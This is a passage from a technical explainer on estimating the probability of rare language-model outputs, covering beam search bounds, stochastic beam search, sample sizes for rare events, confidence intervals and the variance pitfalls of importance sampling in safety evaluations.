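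Their methods use a proposal q that draws only allowed tokens. At each step, it sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and divides the rest by A, the total probability that the target model gives to the allowed tokens. Every output from q belongs to the event, and its importance weight is the product of the A values along the way:

p(y) / q(y) = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₘ.

A fixed beam width makes little sense when the aim is to accumulate probability, so Boyd and colleagues let the width vary. Their coverage-based beam search keeps the smallest set of partial outputs whose total probability under q reaches a chosen level. The change is like moving from top-k to top-p sampling. The required level starts high and falls to its final value during the search, because a constant level could force the search to keep every candidate.

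If the outputs found by the search have a total probability c under q, the captured mass falls short of μ by at most 1 − c. *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models* (Boyd, 2024) proves this bound. No A value exceeds 1, so each event output is at least as probable under q as under the target model. The outputs that the search missed have a total probability of 1 − c under q, so their total probability under the target model is at most 1 − c.

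This limit applies to the absolute error. Covering 95% of q guarantees that the bound is within 0.05 of μ, which is no help if μ is one in a million. The actual error is often much smaller than the limit, but an evaluator who relied on the guarantee alone would have to cover nearly all of q. That would also take an impractical amount of computation. In a letter-by-letter model of Shakespeare's text, the number of partial outputs needed to cover even half of the probability grew exponentially with the number of steps. Boyd and colleagues therefore left the method out of their main comparisons.

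### Sampling what the search missed

Stopping the search early and estimating the rest of μ by sampling takes less compute. For example, if one event output has probability 0.006 and another 4,000 have probability 0.000001 each, or 0.004 in total, then μ = 0.01. A search that finds only the first output gives 0.006, which is 40% below μ, and repeating the search does not reduce the error.

Now draw 1,000 outputs from the target model and count only the hits that the search did not find. Each draw has a probability of 0.004 of being one, so the fraction of new hits is 0.004 on average. Adding it to the captured mass gives an unbiased estimate:

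average estimate = captured mass + (μ − captured mass) = 0.006 + 0.004 = 0.01.

Ignoring hits that the search has already found is essential, because counting them would add the 0.006 twice and give an average of 0.016.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search alone | 0.006 | 0 |
| 1,000 plain samples alone | 0.010 | 0.0031 |
| Beam search plus 1,000 samples for the remainder | 0.010 | 0.0020 |

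The combination also has a smaller standard deviation than plain sampling, because the estimate of the largest part of μ no longer depends on chance. It works with any judge. But if the remainder is very small, the samples will usually contain no new hits, and the estimate will equal the lower bound.

Boyd and colleagues instead used their proposal for the remainder, so that every draw belongs to the event, but they first had to exclude the outputs already found. The search stores the token probabilities it computes in a tree, where each branch is a possible next token. After the search, the procedure sets the probability of each found output's last branch to zero, lowers the probabilities of the branches leading to it accordingly, and rescales the choices at each point to sum to one. If the found outputs made up 60% of the proposal's probability, every other event output becomes 2.5 times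 as likely, and its importance weight shrinks by the same factor.

They also changed how the search chooses which candidates to keep. It sorts the candidates by probability, splits the list in two so that the probabilities within each group are as similar as possible, and keeps the more probable group. The beam is therefore narrow when a few candidates stand out and wider when many are similar.

Boyd and colleagues tested the combination on four small models, trained on product reviews, mobile app use, activity in online courses and Shakespeare's text. For each model, they took 1,000 histories and estimated the probability that a particular item would first appear between 3 and 11 steps later. With equal numbers of network calls, the combination had a lower median error than either beam search or importance sampling on all four models. This improvement isn't guaranteed, because their analysis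 shows that removing an output from the proposal can increase the variance of the remainder, and importance sampling can have a large variance to begin with. The models' vocabularies had fewer than 100 items, and the team did not try the combination on GPT-2, so there is little evidence of how well it works on language models of realistic size.

### Stochastic beam search

Search and sampling can also be combined in a single step. When a few outputs have most of the probability, plain sampling often wastes computation by drawing the same ones repeatedly. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) shows how to draw n different outputs by sampling without replacement.

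Their method adds random noise to the logarithm of every output's probability and takes the n outputs with the highest noisy scores. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, these outputs are an exact sample without replacement. The algorithm can find them without listing every output, which would be impossible, because the highest noisy score among all outputs with a given opening has a known distribution that depends only on the opening's probability. The algorithm draws that score for the opening, then assigns scores to its possible extensions so that the highest equals the opening's score. At each step it keeps the n openings with the highest scores.

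The procedure resembles beam search with noise. An opening's score equals the best score of any output that begins with it, so the search never discards an opening that leads to one of the n highest-scoring outputs. It therefore avoids ordinary beam search's bias against unlikely openings.

Simply adding up the probabilities of the event outputs in the sample would still give an estimate that is too low on average. Kool and colleagues correct for this by dividing each output's probability by its chance of being in the sample. To calculate that chance, they draw one extra output and use its noisy score as a cut-off. If t is the exponential of that score, the estimate is

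μ̂ = Σ p(y) / (1 − exp(−p(y)/t)), over the event outputs among the top n.

The denominator is the probability that an output's noisy score exceeds the cut-off. For example, an output with a one-in-ten chance of inclusion contributes ten times its probability when it is included, so its average contribution equals its probability, and the estimate is unbiased.

The formula weights probable outputs as beam search does and improbable ones as plain sampling does. With t = 0.01, an output with a probability of 0.1 contributes almost exactly 0.1, because it is nearly certain to be in the sample. An output with a probability of 0.00001 contributes about 0.01 when it is sampled, a thousand times its own probability, to compensate for the many runs that miss it. Stochastic beam search therefore helps most when a few outputs hold most of the probability. For long chat answers with roughly 10²¹ effective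 alternatives, drawing without replacement gains almost nothing, because plain sampling would almost never repeat an output anyway. Boyd and colleagues mention stochastic beam search as a possible improvement to their own sampler but did not test it.

### When a bound of zero gives no information

If beam search finds no event outputs, its lower bound is zero. The guarantee above then rules out any single event output with a probability greater than 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 for a beam of 20. But μ could still be large if the event consists of many less probable outputs. For example, an event with a probability of 0.5, spread evenly over a million outputs, could produce a bound of zero.

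How much more an evaluator can conclude depends on the total captured mass, including outputs outside the event. Everything that the search missed could belong to the event, so

μ ≤ captured mass within the event + (1 − total captured mass).

If the outputs found by a search hold 99% of the model's probability and none of them is in the event, as in the refusal example with a beam of 100, the lower bound is zero and μ is at most 0.01. But if they hold only one part in 10¹⁴, which is typical of long chat answers, the upper bound is practically 1, so a lower bound of zero gives no information about μ.

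Cooper and colleagues can tighten this upper bound by pruning outputs that no longer qualify, because those outputs cannot add to μ. The only remaining uncertainty is the probability of the qualifying openings that the beam dropped. They still found the upper bound often too loose to use and reported the lower bound as their estimate. Their search can also stop early and return zero if its best candidate becomes so improbable that 800 like it would total less than 0.001. The search's lower bound then can't reach 0.001, but an opening that the search dropped earlier could still lead to copies of the passage. They therefore describe their beam search rates as lower bounds on how much the models can reproduce.

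A zero for one specific text is exact, because an evaluator can compute that text's probability directly, without a search. For example, the exact wording of the 1,289 *Gatsby* sequences had a probability of zero, so Llama 2 70B cannot produce it from those prefixes under top-k sampling with k = 40. Yet the model's probability of producing a near-verbatim copy was at least 0.001 for every one of these sequences, so an exact zero for one wording doesn't show that the behaviour is rare.

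## How many plain samples does a rare event need?

Plain sampling is unbiased and works for any event a judge can recognise, but its estimates vary widely between runs when hits are rare. Measuring an event's frequency to within about 10% takes roughly 33 times as many samples as a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Measuring the rate

Score each sampled output 1 if it is a hit and 0 if it isn't. The score has mean μ and variance μ(1 − μ). The estimate μ̂ is the average of N independent scores, so its variance is μ(1 − μ)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by μ gives the relative standard error:

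√(μ(1 − μ)/N) / μ = √((1 − μ)/(Nμ)).

For a rare event, 1 − μ is almost 1, so the relative standard error is close to 1/√(Nμ), where Nμ is the expected number of hits. It is 32% with 10 expected hits, 10% with 100 and 1% with 10,000.

Estimating μ with a relative standard error of η therefore takes about 1/(η²μ) samples, or 100/μ for 10% precision. Cooper and colleagues calculate that 1% precision takes 10 million samples at μ = 0.001. At μ = 10⁻⁹, 10% precision takes 10¹¹ samples. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-2 Small, which has only about 120 million parameters, took 0.0046 seconds per 10-token output on one A100 GPU. At that speed, generating 10¹¹ outputs would take almost 15 years.

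### Seeing at least one hit

To keep (1 − μ)ᴺ, the chance that all N samples miss the event, below δ, an evaluator needs

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − μ)) ≈ ln(1/δ)/μ.

For a 95% chance of a hit, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the requirement is about 3/μ samples.

| Event probability μ | Samples for a 50% chance of a hit | Samples for a 95% chance of a hit | Samples for a relative standard error of 10% |
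|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 | 99,900 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 693,000 | 3 million | 100 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 693 million | 3 billion | 100 billion |

One hit shows that the behaviour is possible, if the judge is right, but it gives a poor estimate of the rate. The estimate is even worse if the evaluator stops at the first hit. If μ is 0.001 and the evaluator reports 1/N, where N is the number of samples drawn up to and including the first hit, the average report is about seven times too high, because early hits produce very large values.

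### What zero hits supports

With no hits, μ̂ is zero, but μ may not be. The usual upper limit is the value of μ at which a run of N samples would still contain no hits 5% of the time:

(1 − μ)ᴺ = 0.05, so μ = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug companies use it to estimate an upper bound on the risk of side effects that never occurred in their trials.

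For zero hits in 10,000 samples, the 95% upper limit on μ is 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000), or about 0.0003. A test with no hits is therefore compatible with an average of 300 harmful answers per million queries, and also with none. The 95% means that if μ were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such tests would produce no hits. It is not the probability that μ is below the limit, which also depends on how plausible each value of μ was before the test.

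Safety tests are often much smaller than this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, analyzes AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. Zero harmful answers to 520 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or one in 174, on the model's rate of harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would pass the test 59% of the time, and one that does so once in 10,000 would pass 95% of the time. A clean result is also weak evidence that new training has halved the rate from 0.001 to 0.0005, because it is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. Making it ten times as likely would take about 4,600 prompts.

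All these limits apply only to hits that the judge detects. If the judge misses harmful answers, the true limit is higher. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises a similar concern about medical trials, advising reviewers who find zero events to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for them.

### Intervals for a few hits

Evaluators often report μ̂ ± 1.96 × √(μ̂(1 − μ̂)/N) as a 95% confidence interval. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many samples is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the interval has zero width when there are no hits, which wrongly suggests certainty. With one to three hits, its lower end is negative.

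They advise against using the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, but for rare events even 10,000 can be too few. If μ is 0.0001, 37% of runs of 10,000 samples contain no hits and give an interval from zero to zero, so the supposed 95% interval contains μ at most 63% of the time.

The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this by using the exact probabilities of each number of hits. For 10 hits in 10,000 samples:

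1. The lower end is the μ at which 10 or more hits would occur 2.5% of the time, which is about 0.00048.
2. The upper end is the μ at which 10 or fewer hits would occur 2.5% of the time, which is about 0.00184.

Angell and colleagues give this interval in a footnote but print the upper end as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. The exponent is a misprint, because that value is below the estimate of 10⁻³. They tested a faster method against reference estimates from runs of 10,000 samples. For a request with μ near 0.0001, such an estimate depends on about one hit.

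| Hits in 10,000 samples | Estimate per million | Normal interval per million | Clopper-Pearson interval per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 369 |
| 1 | 100 | −96 to 296 | 2.5 to 557 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 380 to 1,620 | 480 to 1,840 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 8,050 to 11,950 | 8,100 to 12,200 |

The first row gives 369 rather than 300 because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, whereas the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end. Standard software usually returns the two-sided interval.

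Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time, and often more, so they are wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson score interval, an approximation that works well for small samples, or a Bayesian interval in which all rates between 0 and 1 start out equally likely. For 10 hits in 10,000, the Wilson interval runs from 0.00054 to 0.00184 and the Bayesian interval from 0.00055 to 0.00184, so the choice hardly affects the upper end, which matters most for safety.

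### Many samples from few prompts

Repeated answers to one fixed prompt are independent, so 10,000 clean answers do support a limit of 0.0003 for that prompt. Often, though, the evaluator wants the average rate over a population of prompts, and draws n prompts with K answers to each. Answers to the same prompt share its risk, so they aren't independent draws from the population. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of the estimate into two parts:

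variance of μ̂ = (variance of μ between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K) / n.

Sampling more answers per prompt shrinks only the second part. Suppose 1% of prompts produce harm in one answer out of ten and the rest never do. The average rate is then 0.001.

| Samples | Chance of zero hits | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 prompts, one answer each | 0.005% | 32% |
| 100 prompts, 100 answers each | 37% | 104% |
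| 100 prompts, unlimited answers each | 37% | 99% |

With 100 prompts, there is a 37% chance that none of them is risky. In that case, an evaluator who applied the rule of three to the 10,000 answers would report an upper limit of 0.0003, less than a third of the true rate. If every prompt had the same risk of 0.001, the first two designs would be equally good, but an evaluator rarely knows that in advance.

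A limit of 3/n, where n is the number of prompts, is safe however much the risk varies between prompts, as long as they are a random sample of the population. A prompt with risk x gives K clean answers with probability (1 − x)ᴷ, which is at most 1 − x. All n prompts therefore give only clean answers with probability at most (1 − μ)ⁿ, where μ is the average risk. For 100 prompts the limit is 3%, a hundred times the limit from counting answers.

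Kaur describes a standard correction that divides the number of samples by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of samples in each group and ρ is the correlation between samples in the same group. In the example with 100 answers per prompt, ρ is about 0.1 and the design effect is about 10.8, so the 10,000 answers are equivalent to about 925 independent ones. Kaur warns against putting an adjusted count like this into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a model in which the rate varies between groups. But a test with no hits provides no information about ρ, so any limit tighter than 3/n then depends on an assumption about how much prompts differ.

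The correction can be large. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats each prompt as one unit of analysis, so one set of 670 answers counts as 52 units.

Reports that mix counts of prompts and answers can be impossible to interpret. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older chat model that gave five answers to each of 328 prompts. The card reports four cases judged more harmful than a standard refusal, but these are counted by prompt, so a reader can't work out the share of harmful answers.

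### Using next-token probabilities

Counting hits ignores the probabilities the model gives to tokens it doesn't sample. Miller notes that if an event depends only on a one-token answer, an evaluator can read the event's probability directly and eliminate the variance within each prompt.

Exact calculation soon becomes impossible as outputs get longer. Boyd and colleagues show that computing the probability that a token first appears at step K means summing over every sequence of K − 1 other tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, there are about 10¹⁴ such sequences when K = 4.

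Yang, Mittal and colleagues instead average over sampled sequences. Their event is that a given token v appears at least once in an output of L tokens. For each output drawn from the target model, they add up the probability of v at every step until v first appears, or until the output ends:

z = Σ p(v | y₁, …, yₗ₋₁), over all steps l at which v has not yet appeared.

The estimate of μ is the average of z over the samples. Suppose that v has probabilities of 1 × 10⁻⁹, 4 × 10⁻⁹ and 2 × 10⁻⁹ at the three steps of one sampled output, which add up to z = 7 × 10⁻⁹, and that z = 3 × 10⁻⁹ for a second output. The estimate from these two samples is 5 × 10⁻⁹, although neither output contains v.

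The estimate is unbiased. Since v can appear for the first time at only one step, the event probability is the sum, over all steps, of the probability that v first appears there. Given the tokens so far, the next token is v with probability p(v | y₁, …, yₗ₋₁), so replacing the result of the draw (1 if it is v, 0 if not) with this probability leaves the average unchanged. Stopping at the first appearance prevents the sum from counting an output twice. The probabilities must come from the target model's decoding settings, so a token that top-k has removed contributes zero.

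Yang, Mittal and colleagues used about a million 50-token samples from GPT-2 Small. For the rarest token event they report at that length, they estimated the probability μ at 3.97 × 10⁻⁹, with a relative standard error of 0.74%. Those samples would contain 0.004 hits on average, and counting hits would take about 4.6 trillion samples to reach the same precision. The same million samples also give an estimate for every other token in the vocabulary.

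They had to count hits to estimate the probability of another event, that a simple classifier gives an output a profanity score above 0.999. For 10-token outputs from the same model, they estimated a probability of 8.59 × 10⁻⁵, over 20,000 times that of the rare token. Even with 512,000 samples, the relative standard error was still 15%.

The gain is smaller for events that need several tokens, because the formula replaces only the draw that completes the event. For "the", "was" and "connect" appearing in that order within 10 tokens, a sample contributes to the estimate only if the first two words occur in it. The estimate was 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, with a relative standard error of 7.2% from 512,000 samples. Counting would still have been far less accurate, because the expected number of hits in that many samples is only 0.64.

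A single token can cause a similar problem if it is likely only after a rare opening. Suppose v has a probability of 0.5 after an opening that occurs once in a million outputs, and almost zero after any other. A thousand samples will probably miss that opening and give an estimate far below μ. The values of z will also vary little, so the standard error computed from them will be misleadingly small.

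### Why judged events have no such formula

For a token event, the evaluator knows in advance which token completes it, and the network gives that token's probability at each step. A judge that needs the whole answer offers no equivalent list of completing tokens. The corresponding quantity is g, the probability that an output will end up in the event given the tokens so far. Yang, Mittal and colleagues write it as a sum over every possible next token u:

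g(tokens so far) = Σ p(u | tokens so far) × g(tokens so far, then u).

Each g on the right requires another sum of the same kind, until the output is complete and the judge can be applied. For GPT-2, this means summing over about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs when the length is only 10 tokens. Before the first token, g equals μ, so computing g there means computing the very probability we want to estimate.

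An evaluator could apply the idea to only the last token, by running the judge on each sampled answer with every possible final token and weighting the verdicts by the tokens' probabilities. This is unbiased for outputs of fixed length, but it takes tens of thousands of judge calls per sample, and the last token rarely determines whether an answer is harmful. If the evaluator replaces the judge with a keyword check, they can use the token formula again, but it then measures the probability of the keyword, which may appear in a refusal and be missing from a harmful answer.

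## Why can importance sampling have enormous variance?

Importance sampling draws outputs from a proposal that produces the event more often than the target model does, then weights them to correct for the difference. It works with any judge, but its variance depends on how evenly the proposal raises the probabilities of the outputs in the event, including outputs the evaluator has never seen.

### The estimator

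Write p(y) for an output's probability under the target model and q(y) for its probability under the proposal, both for a fixed prompt. The evaluator draws N outputs from the proposal, runs the judge on each and gives every hit the importance weight w(y) = p(y)/q(y). The estimate is

μ̂ = (1/N) × Σ w(y), over the draws that are hits.

For example, if an output has a probability of 0.000001 under the target model and 0.01 under the proposal, the proposal produces it 10,000 times as often as the target model would, so each appearance is given a weight of 0.0001. In 1,000 draws it appears about 10 times and adds about 10 × 0.0001/1,000 = 0.000001 to the estimate, which matches its probability under the target model.

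The same cancellation makes the estimator unbiased. The average contribution of a single draw is

Σ q(y) × p(y)/q(y) = Σ p(y) = μ, over all outputs y in E.

This requires q(y) to be above zero for every event output that the target model can produce. Angell and colleagues state the stricter condition that the proposal must be able to produce every output the target model can. The weaker condition is enough because outputs outside the event contribute nothing to the estimate, whatever their weight.

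### The ideal proposal

The best possible proposal is the target model's own distribution restricted to the event:

q*(y) = p(y | event) = p(y)/μ for outputs in E, and zero for all others.

Every draw is then a hit with weight p(y)/q*(y) = μ, so a single sample gives μ exactly. But writing down q* requires knowing μ, which is what we are trying to estimate.

Drawing from q* one token at a time is no easier. The probability of the next token u would have to be

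q*(u | tokens so far) = p(u | tokens so far) × g(tokens so far, then u)/g(tokens so far),

where g is again the probability that an output will end up in the event given its opening, which is impractical to compute for judged events.

The ideal proposal is still a useful standard because it multiplies the probability of every event output by the same factor, 1/μ, which shows that large amplification does no harm in itself. Yang, Mittal and colleagues note that reliably observing an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ in 512 samples requires amplifying its probability more than a millionfold. The difficulty is amplifying every event output by roughly the same factor.

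### Scarce hits and uneven weights

Let r be the probability that a draw from the proposal is a hit. For each hit, let R be the output's share of the event's probability under the target model, divided by its share under the proposal. The average of R over hits is 1, and its variance is the chi-squared divergence χ². Since each hit has weight (μ/r) × R, the variance of the estimate splits into two parts, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues show:

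variance of μ̂ = (μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

The first term grows as hits become rarer, and is only 1 if half the draws are hits. When the target model is its own proposal, r = μ and χ² = 0, so the formula reduces to the variance of plain sampling.

The second term measures how unevenly the proposal covers the event. It is zero only if the proposal samples the event's outputs in the same proportions as the target model. For example, suppose half the draws land in the event, which consists of two outputs that are equally likely under the target model.

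| Split of hits between the two outputs | χ² | Samples for a relative standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 100 |
| 90% and 10% | 1.8 | 456 |
| 99% and 1% | 24 | 4,950 |
| 99.99% and 0.01% | 2,499 | 499,950 |

In the last row, half the draws hit the event, yet the estimate needs 50 times as many samples as it would with a proposal that covers the event evenly but hits it only 1% of the time. That proposal needs 9,900 samples.

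Giving an output too little probability in the proposal increases the variance far more than giving it too much. With the 90–10 split, the output that the proposal draws too often contributes 0.18 to the χ² of 1.8, and the output it draws too rarely contributes the other 1.6. This is because an output drawn too often gets a small weight, while the weight of one drawn too rarely can be arbitrarily large.

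### How length multiplies the weights

The probability of an output is a product of token probabilities, so its weight is a product of ratios:

w(y) = p(y₁)/q(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁)/q(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)/q(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

Small differences at each token therefore compound. To see how quickly, assume that every draw is a hit and that the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. For example, if the proposal gives a token a probability of 0.50, the target model typically gives it a probability between 0.41 and 0.61, ignoring any amplification common to all outputs.

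The logarithm of the whole weight is a sum of m such terms, so it is roughly normally distributed with variance σ² = 0.04 × m, which makes the weight roughly lognormal. The median of a lognormal weight is e^(−σ²/2) times its mean. The effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative, is e^(−σ²) times the actual number of samples.

| Output length | σ² | Median weight relative to the mean | Effective share of samples |
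|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.4 | 0.82 | 67% |
| 100 tokens | 4 | 0.14 | 1.8% |
| 200 tokens | 8 | 0.018 | 0.034% |
| 500 tokens | 20 | 0.000045 | 2 in a billion |

To keep half the samples effective at 500 tokens, the deviation per token could be at most 0.037. This calculation assumes that the ratios at different tokens are independent, which is a simplification. The weights spread out faster if an output's ratios tend to be all high or all low, and more slowly if the proposal matches the target model exactly at most tokens. Proposals for real models can be designed to match in this way.

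Tests on short outputs barely show the effect. Yang, Mittal and colleagues trained proposals for GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. For 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of μ, they needed an average of 349 samples for 10-token outputs, 255 for 30 tokens and 1,103 for 50. Even with a deviation of 0.2 per token, the effective share at 50 tokens would still be 14%, so these results are weak evidence about chat answers of several hundred tokens.

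### Why a typical run reports too little

In the lognormal example at 500 tokens, the median weight is about 22,000 times smaller than the mean weight, μ. Half of μ comes from outputs with weights more than 22,000 times the mean. The proposal draws one of these outputs only about once in 258,000 samples, and a run that draws none of them underestimates μ.

In a run of N samples, about one weight exceeds the level that each weight has a 1/N chance of exceeding. A typical run's estimate is roughly the part of μ that comes from weights below this level, so it is too low by roughly the part that comes from weights above it.

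| Samples | Approximate share of μ that a typical run reports |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% |
| 22,000 | 29% |
| 1 million | 61% |
| 100 million | 87% |

The estimator is still unbiased, because a few runs draw an enormous weight and overestimate the probability by enough to offset the underestimates in the other runs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues describe the same pattern for language models, with most estimates near μ and rare, extreme overestimates. Unbiasedness is little help to a safety evaluator, because nearly every run gives an underestimate and nobody will carry out the thousands of runs over which the average would be correct.

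### How many samples are enough?

The variance formula implies that the 500-token example needs e²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁸, samples for a relative standard error of 100%. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that this formula can greatly overstate the number needed. They proved that, under conditions that often hold, the necessary and sufficient number is approximately the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions.

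For a rare event, the relevant divergence compares the proposal with the target model's distribution within the event:

L = average of ln(q*(y)/q(y)), over outputs drawn from q*.

In the 500-token example, L is σ²/2 = 10, which gives e¹⁰, or about 22,000 samples.

The variance gives a much larger number because squaring the weights emphasizes outputs that contribute little to μ. Half of the average squared weight comes from outputs whose weights are more than e³⁰ (about 10¹³) times the mean. The proposal draws such an output about once in 5 × 10¹⁸ samples, and together these outputs make up only four millionths of μ, so missing them barely affects the estimate.

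An example from Chatterjee and Diaconis shows a similar gap without the lognormal assumption. The target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and the proposal is 100 tosses of a fair coin. Their formulas give a required sample size of about 3,700 based on the KL divergence and 2.8 million based on the variance.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives required sample sizes based on the chi-squared divergence when the variance is finite and on the exponential of the KL divergence when it is infinite. These requirements are for accuracy over classes of quantities at once, so they don't contradict the smaller sample size for a single event.

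The theorem has two parts. With N = e^(L+t) samples, the average relative error is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2 × √(probability that ln(q*(y)/q(y)) exceeds L + t/2),

where the probability is for outputs drawn from q*. With N = e^(L−t) samples, the estimate will probably fall well short of μ, provided that t is large compared with the spread of the log-ratios.

That spread therefore limits how sharp the threshold is. In the 500-token example, the log-ratios have a standard deviation of about 4.5, or a factor of nearly 90 in either direction, which gives a range from about 250 to 2 million samples. With 22,000 samples, the estimate typically recovers only 29% of μ, as the table above shows. The exponential of the KL divergence is roughly the number of samples at which estimates start to become usable, and an error of 10% requires far more.

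The comparison must be restricted to the event. The target model has zero divergence from itself, so a comparison over all outputs would wrongly imply that plain sampling needs only one sample for any event. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) points out that within the event, the divergence for plain sampling is ln(1/μ), which gives the correct threshold of 1/μ samples. The threshold is also sharp, because all the log-ratios are equal in this case.

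For other proposals, a proof in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) splits the divergence in a way that parallels the variance formula:

e^L = (1/r) × e^(KL divergence of the proposal from the target model within the event).

The factor 1/r is the average number of draws per hit, and the other factor is the penalty for covering the event unevenly.

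### Two routes to the same event

An event can often happen in more than one way. A harmful answer might comply from its first word (route A), or start as a refusal and then comply (route B). Suppose each route has a probability of 0.00005 under the target model, so μ = 0.0001. The evaluator builds a proposal from examples of immediate compliance, and this proposal gives route A a probability of 0.5 and route B 0.000001. If all the answers in a route have the same weight, that weight is 0.0001 for route A and 50 for route B.

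A run of 1,000 samples contains no route B answers with probability 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.999. In that case, about 500 of the samples are route A answers, and the estimate is about 500 × 0.0001/1,000 = 0.00005. A single route B answer adds 50/1,000 = 0.05 to the estimate.

| Route B answers in the run | Share of runs | Estimate | Estimate relative to μ | Standard error computed from the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
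| None | 99.9% | about 0.00005 | 0.5 | 0.0000016 |
| One | 0.1% | about 0.05 | 500 | 0.05 |

The estimate averages exactly 0.0001 over all runs, but no single run comes close to that value. In 999 runs out of 1,000, the evaluator sees hundreds of hits with nearly identical contributions and a standard error of 3%. Yet the true probability is more than 30 standard errors above the estimate in those runs.

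Plain sampling would be less misleading here. In 90% of runs, 1,000 samples from the target model contain no hits. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.003 on the probability, which is loose but correct.

Plain sampling also has the lower variance. In the variance formula for this proposal, the scarcity term is 1 and the term for uneven weights is about 250,000, while the total for plain sampling is 9,999. Although the proposal hits the event 5,000 times as often, it needs about 25 million samples for a relative standard error of 10%, compared with about one million for plain sampling. A proposal that gave each route a probability of 0.25 would need 100 samples.

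The KL divergence also poorly predicts how many samples this example needs. Within the event, the log-ratio is 0 for route A and ln(500,000) ≈ 13.1 for route B, so the average is about 6.6 and its exponential is about 700. Yet even 1,000 samples almost always miss half of μ. Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem still holds, but its upper bound on the average relative error at 1,000 samples is above 200%, because the log-ratios aren't concentrated around their average.

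Beh and colleagues give an exact condition that covers such cases. For a sequence of increasingly difficult problems, the relative error goes to zero if and only if w(y)/(μN) also goes to zero for outputs y drawn from the target model's distribution within the event. In practice, N must be much larger than w(y)/μ for outputs that make up nearly all of the event's probability. For route B, w/μ = 50/0.0001 = 500,000, so N must be much larger than that.

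This kind of failure was known long before language models. A standard approach uses large deviations theory to find the most likely way for a rare event to happen, then shifts the proposal towards it. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, gave examples in which the variance under such proposals grew as the event became rarer, or was even infinite. In all of them, the event could happen in more than one way. They remedied this by giving explicit weight to the less likely ways that the standard approach neglects, but an evaluator can do that only for the ways they know about.

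### Finite and infinite variance

Language models have a finite vocabulary, and evaluators normally set a maximum length, so the number of possible outputs is finite. If the proposal can produce every event output that the target model can, there is a largest weight, and the variance of a single draw's contribution is at most μ times that weight. The weights therefore can't be heavy-tailed in the sense of having infinite variance. They are called heavy-tailed because the largest weights can be so large that, at practical sample sizes, the weights behave as if their variance were infinite.

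Without a maximum length, even a small difference between the two models can make the variance infinite. Suppose that after each token the target model continues with probability 0.9 and the proposal with probability 0.8, and that the two are otherwise identical. To keep the sums simple, let the event include every output, so μ = 1. The average squared weight is

Σ p(y)²/q(y) = 0.05 × (1 + 1.0125 + 1.0125² + …),

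because 0.9²/0.8 = 1.0125. The terms keep growing, so the sum is infinite. The KL divergence is only 0.37, however, and its exponential is 1.4, so the proposal is a reasonable one despite its infinite variance. Stopping all outputs at 1,000 tokens makes the variance finite but still leaves it at about 1.2 million, almost entirely because of very long outputs that neither model would produce in practice.

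Infinite variance is more common when the quantities are continuous. Li and colleagues give an example in which the proposal is a normal distribution narrower than the target, so the weights grow without limit in the tail. Beh and colleagues studied the probability that normally distributed noise exceeds a high threshold in a given direction. As the event becomes rarer, plain sampling needs ever more samples, while the exponential of the KL divergence for the best-fitting normal proposal settles at about 1.5. The estimate from that proposal still has infinite variance, and they conjecture that plain sampling may converge faster once the sample is large enough for plain sampling to produce the event many times.

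### When the proposal can't produce part of the event

If the proposal gives some event outputs a probability of zero, their weights never enter the average. The estimate then converges on the probability of the remaining outputs:

average of μ̂ = μ − (probability of the event outputs that the proposal cannot produce).

If the proposal distribution puts no probability on part of the event, the estimate is biased, and more samples only make the wrong answer look more precise. Li and colleagues point out that an earlier proposal, based on an approximate boundary of the event, put no probability on the far side of that boundary, where part of the event could lie. They added a component to cover that region.

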